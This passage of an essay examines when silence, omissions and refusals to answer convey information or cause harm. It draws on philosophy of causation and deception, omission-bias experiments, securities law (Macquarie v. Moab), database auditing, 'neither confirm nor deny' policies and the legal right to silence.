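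McGrath instead tries to find what distinguishes Barry, and rejects three candidates:

- He was the person most likely to have watered the plant. But an inveterate liar, Larry, might promise to water it because he wants it to die. A passing neighbour might then be likelier to water it, yet Larry's failure is still a cause.
- He morally ought to have watered it. But an alarm clock that doesn't ring can make someone late, and clocks have no moral duties.
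- It was reasonable to expect him to. But Larry could plant evidence that innocent Iris will water the plant. People would then reasonably expect her to do it, and her failure still wouldn't be a cause.

Her own proposal relies on what is normal, meaning what is supposed to happen. An omission causes an event if the missing act would have prevented the event and, by some standard in force, was supposed to prevent it. Standards can come from promises, from the design of a clock, or from biology, as when hearts are supposed to pump blood. They can also come from regular behaviour. If Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant and then forgets, his forgetting is a cause of the plant's death.

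The obvious objection is that causation is a natural relation and shouldn't depend on norms. McGrath answers that many of these norms have nothing to do with human purposes, and she questions whether the natural and the normative are sharply opposed. She also allows that her proposal may describe only when people are willing to call an omission a cause.

The proposal suits conversation because asking a question brings into force a standard that calls for an answer. The colleague's silence can therefore be a cause of the asker's false belief about the manager, while the silence of everyone in Peru, who weren't asked, isn't. Standards can also conflict. In one of McGrath's examples, a customer asks a bank teller for the combination of the safe and the teller gives it. He meets the standard for answering questions but breaks the bank's rules. If the company forbids staff to discuss managers,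 the colleague does the reverse, obeying the rule but leaving the question unanswered. Her silence can still be a cause of the false belief, because only one standard has to call for an answer, but she may not be to blame for it.

### Doing harm and allowing it

The act/omission distinction, as a moral principle, holds that a harmful act is worse than an equally harmful omission. A closely related principle contrasts doing harm with allowing it. McGrath illustrates this with two cases about a man named Jim. In one, he doesn't send Oxfam $40 that he knows would save a child's life. In the other, he shoots a child to stop the child from stealing $40 from him. Either way a child dies and Jim keeps his $40, but nearly everyone thinks the shooting is worse.

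The distinction between acting and not acting doesn't always coincide with the distinction between doing and allowing. If a friend is on her way to warn the asker about the manager and the colleague tells the friend not to bother, the colleague has acted, but arguably has only allowed the asker to remain ignorant.

In an influential 1989 defence, the philosopher Warren Quinn argued that people need stronger rights against harmful interference than rights to other people's help, because otherwise their bodies and lives wouldn't really belong to them. The argument applies well to speech, since anyone can avoid lying by keeping quiet, but a person who had to correct every false belief she came across would have little time for anything else. It gives less support to the colleague, who had already heard the question and could have answered in a sentence. Her freedom to run her own life doesn't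 depend much on being allowed to stay silent in that case, unless she had reason to fear the manager.

Bennett objected that the distinction between doing and allowing amounts to very little. If John wants Ivan to eat something that will make him ill, John has only a few ways to suggest it but countless ways of not stopping Ivan from choosing it himself, such as reading the menu, looking out of the window or talking about the weather. Bennett argued that the number of ways to bring something about can't matter morally, and he made the same kind of argument about other differences, such as whether the person moved. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer and R. M. Hare reach a similar conclusion because they judge decisions by their intended consequences. Defenders of the distinction can reply that it rests on the rights of the person affected rather than on a count of movements. They still have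 to explain why John's silence seems so bad when he could have warned Ivan without giving up anything he had a right to.

### Judging a harmful silence

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, based an experiment on the case of John and Ivan, in which the omission is a silence. John is about to play the tennis star Ivan Lendl in the final of a club tournament, with $20,000 for the winner and $10,000 for the loser. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. John thinks he would have a chance of winning if a stomach ache kept Ivan awake. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both, Ivan gets ill and John wins.

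Fifty-seven students rated how immoral John was in each ending, on a scale from 0 to −100, and wrote down their reasons. They also read about Ellen, who sees a car accident and wants to protect the driver at fault because she knows him. She either tells the police that the other driver caused it or tells them nothing. John's story compares silence with misleading advice, and Ellen's compares silence with a lie.

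Across the paper's experiments, participants often rated the harmful omission as less immoral than the act, and those who did tended to think that the omission hadn't caused the outcome. Spranca and colleagues call this omission bias. Their stories kept motive and knowledge the same across the endings. They point out that in ordinary life there are good reasons to be more lenient about omissions, which often come from ignorance and usually involve less effort and malice. They think people apply this rule of thumb even when those reasons are absent. The bias may also suit people, since those who feel responsible only for the harm they actively cause needn't worry about the help they don't give.

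Each participant saw all the endings side by side, so critics wondered whether people would make the same distinction if they saw only one. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested this with 313 Americans, who each read one ending per story. People still judged the act more harshly. The difference in immorality was a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and the difference in responsibility was similar. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average difference of about the same size. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations, and some of the paper's tests suggested that journals were more likely to publish favourable results.

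Jamison and colleagues also found that participants thought the silent character had intended the harm less, although both versions of the tennis story report John's plan in the same words. Some participants may have reasoned that a person who recommends the dressing is more committed to the plan than one who merely takes advantage of a mistake. If so, part of what looks like bias is a judgement about intention. The experiments can't settle whether the rest is a mistake, because that depends on whether Bennett is right.

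In real conversations, nobody can read John's thoughts. Ivan would learn only that John had sat at the table without mentioning the pepper, and John could easily have forgotten. People may be lenient about silence largely because, as Lackey argued about silence and assent, it has so many innocent explanations.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving by omission

John and Ellen can each leave someone with a false impression without saying anything false. In *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan identified four effects a deceiver can have on someone's beliefs. The deceiver can either help bring about each effect or allow it to happen, which makes eight kinds of deception. John and the salad dressing can illustrate all eight.

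| What happens to Ivan's beliefs | John helps to bring it about | John allows it |
|---|---|---|
| He comes to believe that the dressing has no pepper in it | John tells him so | The waiter tells him so by mistake, and John doesn't correct it |
| He goes on believing this | He says so, and John agrees | He says so, and John keeps quiet |
| He stops believing that it has pepper in it | John makes him doubt his memory of the recipe | The waiter makes him doubt it, and John keeps quiet |
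| He never learns that it has pepper in it | John hides the list of ingredients | John doesn't mention the pepper |

In the experiment, silent John is in the bottom right corner, because the possibility of pepper never crosses Ivan's mind. Many people would say John keeps Ivan in the dark but doesn't deceive him. The objection has some force, since Ivan may have no belief about pepper at all. But he does believe the dressing is safe to eat, and John knows this is false.

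Lying is much narrower than deceiving. Chisholm and Feehan held that a liar asserts something he doesn't believe, and that asserting it gives the hearer a right to expect that he does believe it. A lie is therefore a breach of faith in a way that other deceptions aren't. Silence ordinarily gives no such assurance, so strictly speaking nobody can lie by omission, although OpenAI uses the phrase "lying by omission" in its rules. People can create exceptions by agreement. If a burglar agrees to whistle when the police come, then sees them and deliberately stays silent, he comes close to lying to his partner.

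Someone who misleads without lying says something true, or at least not false, and lets the hearer infer something false. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul argued that misleading is generally no better morally than lying. In one example, a murderer cooks a meal in peanut oil for a guest with a severe peanut allergy. The guest asks whether the meal contains peanuts, and the murderer truthfully says it doesn't. We wouldn't think better of him for avoiding a lie. Saul allows that the distinction can matter in special settings such as a courtroom, and that a person's choice between lying and misleading may tell us something about their character.

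The colleague's non-answers don't fit neatly into the table. Saying "I'd rather not say" is an act, while staying silent and leaving competence off a list of virtues are omissions. Any of the three might convince the asker that a good manager is bad. Yet the refusal is usually the most honest, because the asker can tell that an answer is missing. The list is the least honest if the colleague expects the asker to take it as complete. The line between acts and omissions is therefore a poor guide when the harm comes from misinforming people, and it matters more whether the hearer can tell that something has been left out.

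### Inferences that a speaker could foresee

Most of these cases involve someone who wants the hearer to believe something false, but the colleague may not want that. Suppose the manager is excellent and the company forbids staff to discuss managers. The colleague says "I'd rather not say". She expects the asker to think worse of the manager as a result, and she regrets it.

She doesn't intend the false belief, because her plan doesn't depend on it. She would have obeyed the rule just as well if the asker had concluded nothing. John's plan, by contrast, depends on Ivan's not knowing about the pepper. So she isn't a deceiver in the way he is, but she could have prevented the mistake by adding that the rule covers every manager, good or bad. If she foresaw the mistake and could have corrected it so easily, it is hard to see why her good intentions should excuse her completely. Her excuse is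 stronger if the explanation would itself break a confidence.

She may also never have thought about how the refusal would sound. In his account of forgetting, Clarke argues that a person can be to blame for an omission she wasn't aware of, provided that she was free to act and that her lack of awareness "falls below a cognitive standard that applies to her". The standard depends on her abilities and situation. Most adults can predict how "I'd rather not say" will come across, so the colleague has little excuse for not foreseeing it. By contrast, Saul's referee, who praised Felix's typing because he believed Felix was applying to be a typist, could not have known that the letter would reach a philosophy committee.

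Clarke suggests at one point that a person's past success helps set the standard she is held to, so someone who usually remembers the milk falls below it when she forgets. Nelkin and Rickless object that this excuses a person with a good memory who has seldom bothered to use it. Similarly, a tactless colleague judged only by her own record could excuse every careless remark by pointing to earlier ones. It seems fairer to judge her by what she is capable of noticing.

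Responsibility also seems to require that the colleague could have made a difference. In a well-known example, a man on a beach sees a child struggling in the water, believes he could easily save her, and decides not to bother. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him. Many philosophers hold that he isn't responsible for the child's not being saved, though he is to blame for not trying. Similarly, an asker who had already decided that the colleague would cover for the manager might have dismissed anything she said. That would give her a similar excuse for the asker's false belief, but not for failing to explain herself.

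Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility always requires the ability to do otherwise. Clarke (2011) asks in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* whether the requirement applies equally to acts and omissions. His later book discusses a variant without sharks, in which someone monitoring the man's thoughts would have changed his mind if he had seriously considered a rescue. Some philosophers hold this man responsible even though he couldn't have saved the child either, but Clarke is uncertain.

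### Half-truths and pure omissions in US securities law

Investors rely on what companies tell them, so courts have had to decide when a company's silence counts as fraud. The US Supreme Court considered this question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). In 2016, a United Nations agency had adopted a limit of 0.5 per cent on the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020. A Macquarie subsidiary stored large quantities of No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically close to 3 per cent sulphur, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents in the following years. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining. Its share price fell by about 41 per cent, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued.

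Moab relied on two rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their income. Rule 10b-5(b), an antifraud rule that investors can sue under, prohibits making false statements of material fact and leaving out facts needed to keep the "statements made" from misleading investors. Moab argued that a company breaks Rule 10b-5(b) whenever it breaks Item 303 by saying nothing. An appeals court agreed, but courts elsewhere in the country had taken a different view.

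The justices unanimously rejected the argument. They distinguished a half-truth, a true statement that leaves out critical qualifications, from a pure omission, which is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. A seller tells a half-truth if he mentions two new roads that may run near a property but not a third that might cut through it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion also compares two children who have each eaten a whole cake. One says nothing to his parents, and the other tells them he had dessert. Only the second has told a half-truth, and Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths and lies.

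Moab and the US government replied, with good reason, that reasonable investors know companies must report every known trend of this kind, so they will take a report that doesn't mention one to mean that managers know of none. The patient with the painful shoulder reasoned the same way about the list of treatments, but investors have more reason to trust this inference because the law requires the list of trends to be complete. The Supreme Court didn't deny that investors think this way. It replied that accepting the argument would mean ignoring the words "statements made" and turning a rule about fraud into a rule about disclosure.

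The Court also pointed to section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file when offering securities to the public. Neither Congress nor the SEC used similar words in the provisions Moab relied on. "That omission (unlike a pure omission) is telling," Sotomayor wrote. She drew a conclusion from words that lawmakers had left out, on the assumption that they knew how to include them.

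A company that stays silent when it has a duty to disclose therefore breaches that duty, but its silence is not automatically misleading. In Clarke's terms, the duty supplies the norm that makes the silence an omission. The SEC can act against a company that violates Item 303, but investors suing for fraud under Rule 10b-5(b) must show that the missing fact turned something the company said into a half-truth.

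Under the decision, the colleague's list of virtues looks worse than her silence, because leaving out the criticism could make the list misleading. "I'd rather not say" would probably count as silence. The justices took the principle that silence isn't misleading without a duty to disclose from *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), and a footnote in that case treats "no comment" as generally equivalent to saying nothing. The law thus treats a spoken refusal as an omission, although speaking is plainly an act.

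A pointed silence is harder to classify. If the colleague holds the asker's eye and says nothing, the circumstances give her silence a meaning, so it isn't a pure omission by the Supreme Court's definition. But she hasn't made a statement in the ordinary sense either. The justices declined to decide what counts as "statements made", or when a statement is misleading as a half-truth. They sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether Macquarie had told any half-truths. The law firm Katten, in *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omissions Liability Under Rule 10b-5*, predicted that lawyers would now fight over whether a given silence is a pure omission or a half-truth. Investors have reason to search a company's reports for a sentence that the missing fact makes misleading.

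## Whether a non-answer can be made to carry no message

In the Macquarie case, the Supreme Court accepted that some silences have no particular meaning. In their 1967 book *Pragmatics of Human Communication*, Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson had claimed that every silence carries a message when people are in each other's company. They argued that behaviour has no opposite, because someone who sits still and says nothing is still behaving. If all behaviour in the presence of others has message value, it follows that "one cannot not communicate". For example, when an air passenger sits with his eyes closed, the passenger in the next seat usually understands that he doesn't want to talk and leaves him alone.

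Communication courses commonly teach the sentence as one of the book's axioms. A First Look, an outline that accompanies a textbook, summarises it as "Communication is inevitable". If the axiom is right, the colleague can't avoid telling the asker something about the new manager, however she declines to answer.

### The dispute over the axiom

In *On Whether One Can(not) Not Communicate* (1990), Michael Motley challenged the axiom that one cannot not communicate, arguing that it makes communication almost the same thing as behaviour. He argued that it also contradicts four ideas usually taught in the same textbooks: communication is interactive, it involves encoding (putting a thought or aim into a message), people do it by exchanging symbols, and a message can come across more or less accurately. He contrasted asking someone to pass the salt with seasoning one's own food. A cook who watches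 a guest add salt may conclude that the soup was bland, but the guest has encoded nothing for the cook, so there is no message to receive accurately or inaccurately. For Motley, an action is not communication merely because someone interprets it.

Beavin, by then Janet Beavin Bavelas, replied in the same journal that year. She separated behaviour that communicates from behaviour that is merely informative, and so gave up the broadest reading of the axiom she had helped write. According to *Pragmatics of human communication*, a page about the book from her own university, the University of Victoria, much of her group's research derives from, "or even challenges", the book's ideas.

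*On (Not) Observing Behavior Interactionally* (Beach, 1990) criticised both sides. Motley had imagined saying "Hi" to someone in a corridor and getting no acknowledgement, which he described as a speaker failing to reach a goal. Beach replied that this leaves out the other person. A greeting makes a return greeting due, just as a question makes an answer due in Schegloff's work, so people notice when none comes and draw inferences from its absence. Beach also thought the axiom's weak point might be its first word, "one", because it makes the axiom about a single person's behaviour, although its writers cared about sequences of behaviour between people.

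Beach is right that a missing greeting matters because of what came before it, but this shows only that people draw conclusions from the absence. Motley could accept that without calling the absence communication. Demeter (2012) argues that the axiom is "either false or meaningless", and the air passenger helps show why someone might think so. If he is really asleep, he is not telling his neighbour anything, and the axiom is false in the ordinary sense of "communicate". If sleeping counts as communicating because a neighbour could learn from it, the axiom is true only because its supporters define the word that way. A later reference chapter, also titled *Pragmatics of Human Communication*, calls some of the book's axioms "controversial and overstated", though of lasting use to students.

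### What a speaker can avoid meaning

A non-answer can easily lack speaker meaning. A colleague who doesn't hear a question about the manager means nothing by her silence. If she hears it and says "I'd rather not say", she means that she won't answer, but she need not mean anything about the manager.

Someone who declines to discuss a manager can often avoid an implicature if she and the person asking both know of a rule against discussing managers, because the rule is enough to explain her refusal. She can also try to cancel the implicature by adding "and don't read anything into that."

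A refusal to give an opinion of a manager is still evidence of the speaker's opinion, even if she adds a disclaimer or cites a rule against answering. Colleagues who think well of a manager seldom need to say "don't read anything into that", so the phrase may make the asker more suspicious. Even when a rule fully explains the refusal, the asker can wonder whether the speaker would have bent it for a manager she liked.

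### When a refusal is no evidence at all

A refusal is evidence about a question unless it is equally probable under every answer the hearer thinks possible. If it is equally probable under all of them, the likelihood ratio between any two is one, so Bayes' rule leaves the hearer's beliefs about the answer unchanged.

Information theory has a measure of how far a policy of refusing falls short of this. The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Let T be the truth about the manager (bad or not) and R be what the colleague does (refuse or start to answer). Then:

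I(T; R) = Σ P(t, r) × log₂ [P(t, r) / (P(t) × P(r))]

The sum is over every combination of a truth *t* and a response *r*, and it is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability *p*, the uncertainty is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

In the earlier example, one manager in five was bad, and the colleague refused to answer with probability 0.9 if the manager was bad and 0.1 if not. A refusal therefore raised the probability that the manager was bad from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

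1. Before asking, the asker's uncertainty is about 0.72 bits.
2. In 26 per cent of conversations the colleague refuses. The probability that the manager is bad rises to 0.69, and the uncertainty becomes about 0.89 bits.
3. In the other 74 per cent she starts to answer. The probability falls to 0.03, and the uncertainty becomes about 0.18 bits.
4. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.26 × 0.89 + 0.74 × 0.18, or about 0.36 bits.
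5. The mutual information is the difference, 0.72 − 0.36, which is about 0.36 bits.

Learning whether the colleague will talk therefore removes, on average, about half of the asker's uncertainty before she says anything about the manager. A refusal moves the asker's belief a long way, from 0.2 to 0.69, but leaves the asker less certain than before, because 0.69 is closer to an even chance.

If the colleague refused to answer with probability 0.6 when the manager wasn't bad, the mutual information would fall to about 0.05 bits. It reaches zero only when the two refusal rates are equal, because T and R are then independent and every logarithm in the sum is log 1, which is zero.

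The average information conveyed can be small even when each refusal reveals a lot, though. With the earlier refusal rates of 0.9 and 0.1 per cent, the mutual information is only about 0.002 bits because she hardly ever refuses, but each refusal still has a likelihood ratio of nine. Refusals reveal nothing only if the two rates are equal.

A refusal carries no message if the speaker refuses equally often whatever her answer would be, even if she doesn't refuse often. A colleague who tossed a coin to decide whether to discuss a manager would reveal nothing by refusing, but her answers the other half of the time would reveal a good deal. To keep the matter private, she has to refuse every time.

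Two refusals in the same words may also differ in other ways that provide evidence, such as a longer pause when the manager is bad. And a refusal has to be equally likely whether or not the manager is bad, given everything else the hearer knows. A colleague might toss a coin in private and refuse to discuss bad managers if it lands heads, and all others if it lands tails. An asker who can't see the coin learns nothing from a refusal, because its probability is one half either way. An asker who saw the coin learns from the refusal whether the manager is bad.

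### A refusal that gives away the secret

Computer scientists ran into this problem with databases that answer questions about groups while protecting each person's data. A hospital might let researchers ask for the total or the largest of several patients' measurements, but not for any one patient's. A program called an auditor checks each question and refuses it if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal one person's data. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) showed in *Simulatable auditing* that the refusals can also reveal a person's data.

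Suppose a database holds three numbers, and a user has already learned that the largest is 9. She now asks for the largest of the first two. If the answer is less than 9, the third number must be 9, so a careful auditor refuses to answer. If the answer is 9, she learns that one of the first two is 9 but can't work out any single number, so the auditor answers. Because she knows how the auditor works, she can conclude from a refusal that the third number is 9, which is what the refusal was meant to hide.

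In another example, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. If the largest is 7, the numbers could be 7, 7 and 1, or 7, 5 and 3, in any order, so the answer doesn't reveal anyone's number. Only an answer of 5 would reveal all three numbers, because each would have to be 5. If an auditor refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals them too.

The remedy is for the auditor to decide whether to answer without looking at the data. It uses only the questions so far and the answers to them, which the user already knows, and refuses if any set of numbers consistent with those answers would make the next answer dangerous. Kenthapadi and colleagues call such an auditor "simulatable" because the user could run the same check herself. She can predict a refusal before she asks, so she learns nothing new about the numbers from it.

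| The three numbers | Largest of the first two | Auditor that looks at the data | Auditor that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9 | 7 | Refuses, which exposes the 9 | Refuses |
| 9, 5, 7 | 9 | Answers | Refuses |

In the second row, an answer would have been harmless, but the auditor has to withhold it so that the user can learn nothing from the refusal in the first row. What a user can learn also depends on the order of her questions. If she had started by asking for the largest of the first two, the auditor could have answered, and would then have refused to give the largest of all three.

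In the example with the total, the auditor is far too strict. It must always refuse to give the largest number, because the three numbers might all be 5, however unlikely that is. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore considered a weaker standard, under which the auditor may answer if the answer is unlikely to change the user's beliefs about any one number very much. The auditor must still decide without consulting the real data. The title of their longer 2013 version begins with the problem, *Denials leak information*.

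*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that works out everything a refusal would reveal and counts it as known to the user when checking later questions. A refusal, like any other answer, may then reveal something as long as it doesn't reveal too much. UT Austin's lecture slides *Query Auditing* list alternatives to auditing, such as adding random noise to the answers. Every question then gets a slightly wrong number, so the user has no refusals to interpret.

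### Lying instead of refusing

A database could also protect a secret by lying. Piero Bonatti and Joachim Biskup, who worked on the problem separately and together from the 1990s, compared lying with refusing to answer. In their usual setting, a policy lists facts that the user must not be able to confirm, such as that a certain patient has AIDS, but the user may learn that the patient doesn't have it.

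If a system refused to say whether a patient has AIDS only when the patient does, the refusal would confirm the diagnosis. It therefore has to refuse for every patient, which withholds a harmless "no" about those without AIDS. A system that lies answers "no" for every patient, which is true of those without AIDS. Because each system responds the same way for every patient, a user who knows the policy learns nothing about the patient from the response. But a user who doesn't know the policy will believe the "no" and may be badly misled.

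Lying also causes problems when a user asks several questions in a row. Suppose a patient's AIDS and hepatitis are both secret, and the system truthfully tells a user that the patient has one or the other. If the user then asks whether it is AIDS, "yes" would reveal the AIDS and "no" would reveal the hepatitis. A system that can only lie must avoid this by denying from the start that the patient has either illness. One that can also refuse may answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second. That refusal is safe because both replies were dangerous and the system would have refused whichever illness the patient had. Biskup and Bonatti found that neither lying nor refusing gave fuller answers in every case, and later showed that a suitable mixture could give fuller answers than either alone.

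Biskup and Weibert studied refusal in databases where a fact may be missing, so the true answer to a question could be "undefined". They assumed that the user knows what the policy protects and how the program decides when to refuse. Security researchers make this assumption because an attacker might find out both, but it is also useful for honesty, because a user who knows the rule has no reason to misread a refusal.

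Researchers are still working out how much such systems must withhold. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) addresses databases that come with an ontology, a formal description of how the things in them are related. A user can combine the ontology with the system's answers to deduce unstated facts. "Cooperativity" here is close to Grice's sense, since the researchers want the system to be as informative as it can while protecting secret information.

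### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Governments use the same remedy when they say they can "neither confirm nor deny" something. Americans call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep editors from publishing the story, the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), an appeals court accepted that an agency might need to reply this way, but required the CIA to explain its reasons in public as fully as it could.

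An ordinary refusal would have revealed that records existed. To avoid this, an agency has to give the same reply whether or not it has records. Suppose 1,000 people each ask whether an intelligence service holds a file on them, and it holds files on ten. If it tells the other 990 that it has nothing, its refusals identify all ten. If it gives everyone the same reply, each person still has a 1 per cent chance of being on file. If it tells 500 of the people without files that it has nothing on them, the chance for each of the remaining 500 doubles to 2 per cent.

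The pressure to make exceptions can be great. In 2003, newspapers reported that Freddie Scappaticci, from Belfast, was "Stakeknife", a British Army agent inside the IRA. He denied it. Since the IRA killed informers, he asked a government minister to say publicly that the report was untrue, but she would neither confirm nor deny it. A Belfast court upheld her decision. If ministers denied such reports when they were false, people would take a refusal to comment as confirmation the next time. To protect real agents, the policy would have required the same reply to an innocent person named in the newspapers, leaving him in the same danger.

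Hearers who learn nothing from a reply still have to act, and they act on what they already believed. In 1985, New Zealand's government, which had banned nuclear-armed ships, turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. The ship could carry nuclear weapons, and the United States would neither confirm nor deny that any of its ships did. The policy hid whether the *Buchanan* was carrying them, but it also prevented the navy from giving a reassurance that might have got the ship into port. The dispute led the United States to suspend its defence obligations to New Zealand.

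The formula also stops working once officials have talked publicly about the subject. In 2013, in *ACLU v. CIA*, the same appeals court rejected the CIA's claim that it could not say whether it had any records about drone strikes. The president and other officials had already discussed the strikes, and the judges didn't find it plausible that the agency had no interest in them.

Some companies deliberately make their future silence informative. US law can forbid a company from revealing that it has received a demand for its users' data. Reddit, an online discussion site, stated in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received certain demands of this kind. Reddit left the statement out of the next year's report, and many readers concluded that a demand had arrived. The company's chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything either way. A company that had never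 made the statement could have received the same demand without anyone noticing a change.

### The right to silence

Courts that protect a defendant's silence face a harder task, because they can't make every defendant stay silent. They can only tell jurors how to interpret a defendant's silence.

English and American defendants once could not give sworn evidence at their own trials, so jurors could not hold it against a defendant that he hadn't. This was close to pooling, in which everyone behaves the same way and silence reveals nothing, but it was incomplete because many defendants could make an unsworn statement. Maine changed the rule for criminal trials in 1864 and England in 1898. Once defendants could testify, jurors could wonder why one chose not to. Lawmakers tried to prevent jurors from drawing conclusions from that choice. The 1898 Act barred prosecutors from commenting on a defendant's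 failure to testify, and a US federal law of 1878 said that it should create no presumption against him.

The US Supreme Court extended that protection in *Griffin v. California* (1965). A jury had convicted Eddie Dean Griffin of murder after the prosecutor pointed out that Griffin had not testified about what happened. The Court held that such comments penalize defendants for using their Fifth Amendment right not to be compelled to testify against themselves. It didn't claim that silence is uninformative. "What the jury may infer, given no help from the court, is one thing," Justice William Douglas wrote. American law lets juries in civil cases draw adverse conclusions when someone claims the same privilege. The criminal rule therefore forbids an inference without removing the reasons for drawing it.

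In *Salinas v. Texas* (2013), Genovevo Salinas went voluntarily to a police station and answered questions about a double murder for most of an hour. When an officer asked whether the shotgun shells from the scene would match his gun, he looked at the floor, bit his lip and said nothing, then answered the questions that followed. Prosecutors told the jury about his reaction. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, and three of the five justices in the majority reasoned that he had never said he was relying on his right to silence. Justice Samuel Alito observed that people fall silent for other reasons, such as because they are thinking up a lie, are embarrassed or are protecting someone else.

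On this reasoning, a suspect must speak for his silence to be protected. Alito's list of reasons for silence is sound, but it could equally support the opposite ruling, since a silence with so many possible causes is weak evidence of any one of them. Salinas's silence was revealing because he had answered everything else. A suspect who refuses every question from the start reveals much less, which is one reason defence lawyers often advise doing so.

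In England, section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a jury draw "such inferences as appear proper" from a defendant's failure to mention a fact to the police if he later relies on it in court and could reasonably have been expected to mention it when questioned. The police must warn suspects of this before questioning them. Jurors can't convict on silence alone, and they can draw an inference only if the suspect had the chance to consult a lawyer.

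The law changed how suspects behave as well as what jurors may conclude from silence. *The Right of Silence* (Bucke, Street and Brown, 2000), a study for the British Home Office, found that the share of suspects who refused all police questions fell from 10 to 6 per cent, and the share who refused some fell from 13 to 10 per cent. Confessions did not become more common. If the people who started talking were mostly innocent, refusing to answer became stronger evidence of guilt than it had been before the law took effect. The figures can't show whether this happened, because nobody knows how many suspects in each group were guilty.

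Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein used game theory in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000) to argue that protecting silence helps innocent suspects who speak. If jurors can hold silence against suspects, guilty ones will tell lies that resemble innocent people's stories, and jurors will trust all such stories less. If silence is safe, some guilty suspects will choose it, and jurors can give more credit to those who speak. The benefit depends on guilty suspects believing that jurors will ignore their silence.

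### Whether jurors ignore what they are told to ignore

Telling jurors to ignore a defendant's silence may not work. Shaffer and Case (1982), in *On the Decision to Testify in One's Own Behalf*, found that mock jurors thought worse of a defendant who withheld testimony. Most research on whether jurors follow such instructions concerns other forbidden evidence, such as an illegally obtained confession. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 of these studies in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. They found that the evidence still affected verdicts after a judge told jurors to disregard it, though jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained why.

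The reason people are given for ignoring something also affects whether they ignore it. Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, had people read about a murder trial that included a secretly recorded confession. When the judge excluded the recording because it was hard to make out, they largely ignored it. When he excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally, it still influenced them. People seem much less able to set aside information they think is true but forbidden than information they think is worthless.

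Most jury instructions about silence forbid jurors to infer guilt from it. In *Lakeside v. Oregon* (1978), a defence lawyer asked the judge not to give such an instruction, saying it would be like waving a red flag in front of the jury. The Supreme Court held that the judge could give it anyway. A judge might do better to explain that many innocent defendants don't testify because they are nervous or because their lawyers advise against it, so silence is weaker evidence of guilt than jurors suppose. But some explanations carry messages of their own. A defendant with previous convictions may stay silent because testifying would let the prosecutor mention them, and a juror who knows this may start to wonder about his record. These experiments all used mock jurors, whose verdicts have no real consequences, so they may understate how seriously real jurors take a judge's instructions.

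### What it costs to give nothing away

The colleague's company could try to make "I'd rather not say" meaningless by forbidding all staff to discuss any manager. But good managers would lose their recommendations, and people joining a team would lose warnings about bullies. An employer who will confirm only someone's dates of employment makes a similar trade-off. Nobody can read anything into such a reference, but it helps the best former employees no more than the worst.

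The unravelling of silence in markets suggests that people with good news would be constantly tempted to break the rule. Suppose every colleague keeps quiet about bad managers, but three in ten break the rule to reassure an asker about the others. The chance of a refusal is then 1 for bad managers and 0.7 for the rest, so a refusal raises the probability that the manager is bad from 0.2 to about 0.26. The rule still explains the refusal, so the colleague implicates nothing about the manager, but her refusal is some evidence against him. To remove that evidence, the company would have to stop its staff from reassuring people about good managers.

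The asker must also know about the rule. Someone who has never heard of it will treat an uninformative refusal as a bad sign, much as someone unaware of the database's policy would believe its false answers. A company that wants its silence to carry no message therefore has to announce which subjects it won't comment on.

Announcing a policy of not answering also conveys information. A refusal that reveals nothing about a particular manager still shows that managers are a guarded subject, and an intelligence agency that can neither confirm nor deny having a certain kind of record shows that such records would matter. The usual defence is to guard a wider subject. An AI assistant that declines all questions about medicines reveals nothing about any particular medicine, but each widening of the subject turns away more people with harmless questions. The timing of a rule can also be revealing.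 If a company forbids talk about managers a week after a new one arrives, staff will infer that the rule concerns the new manager.
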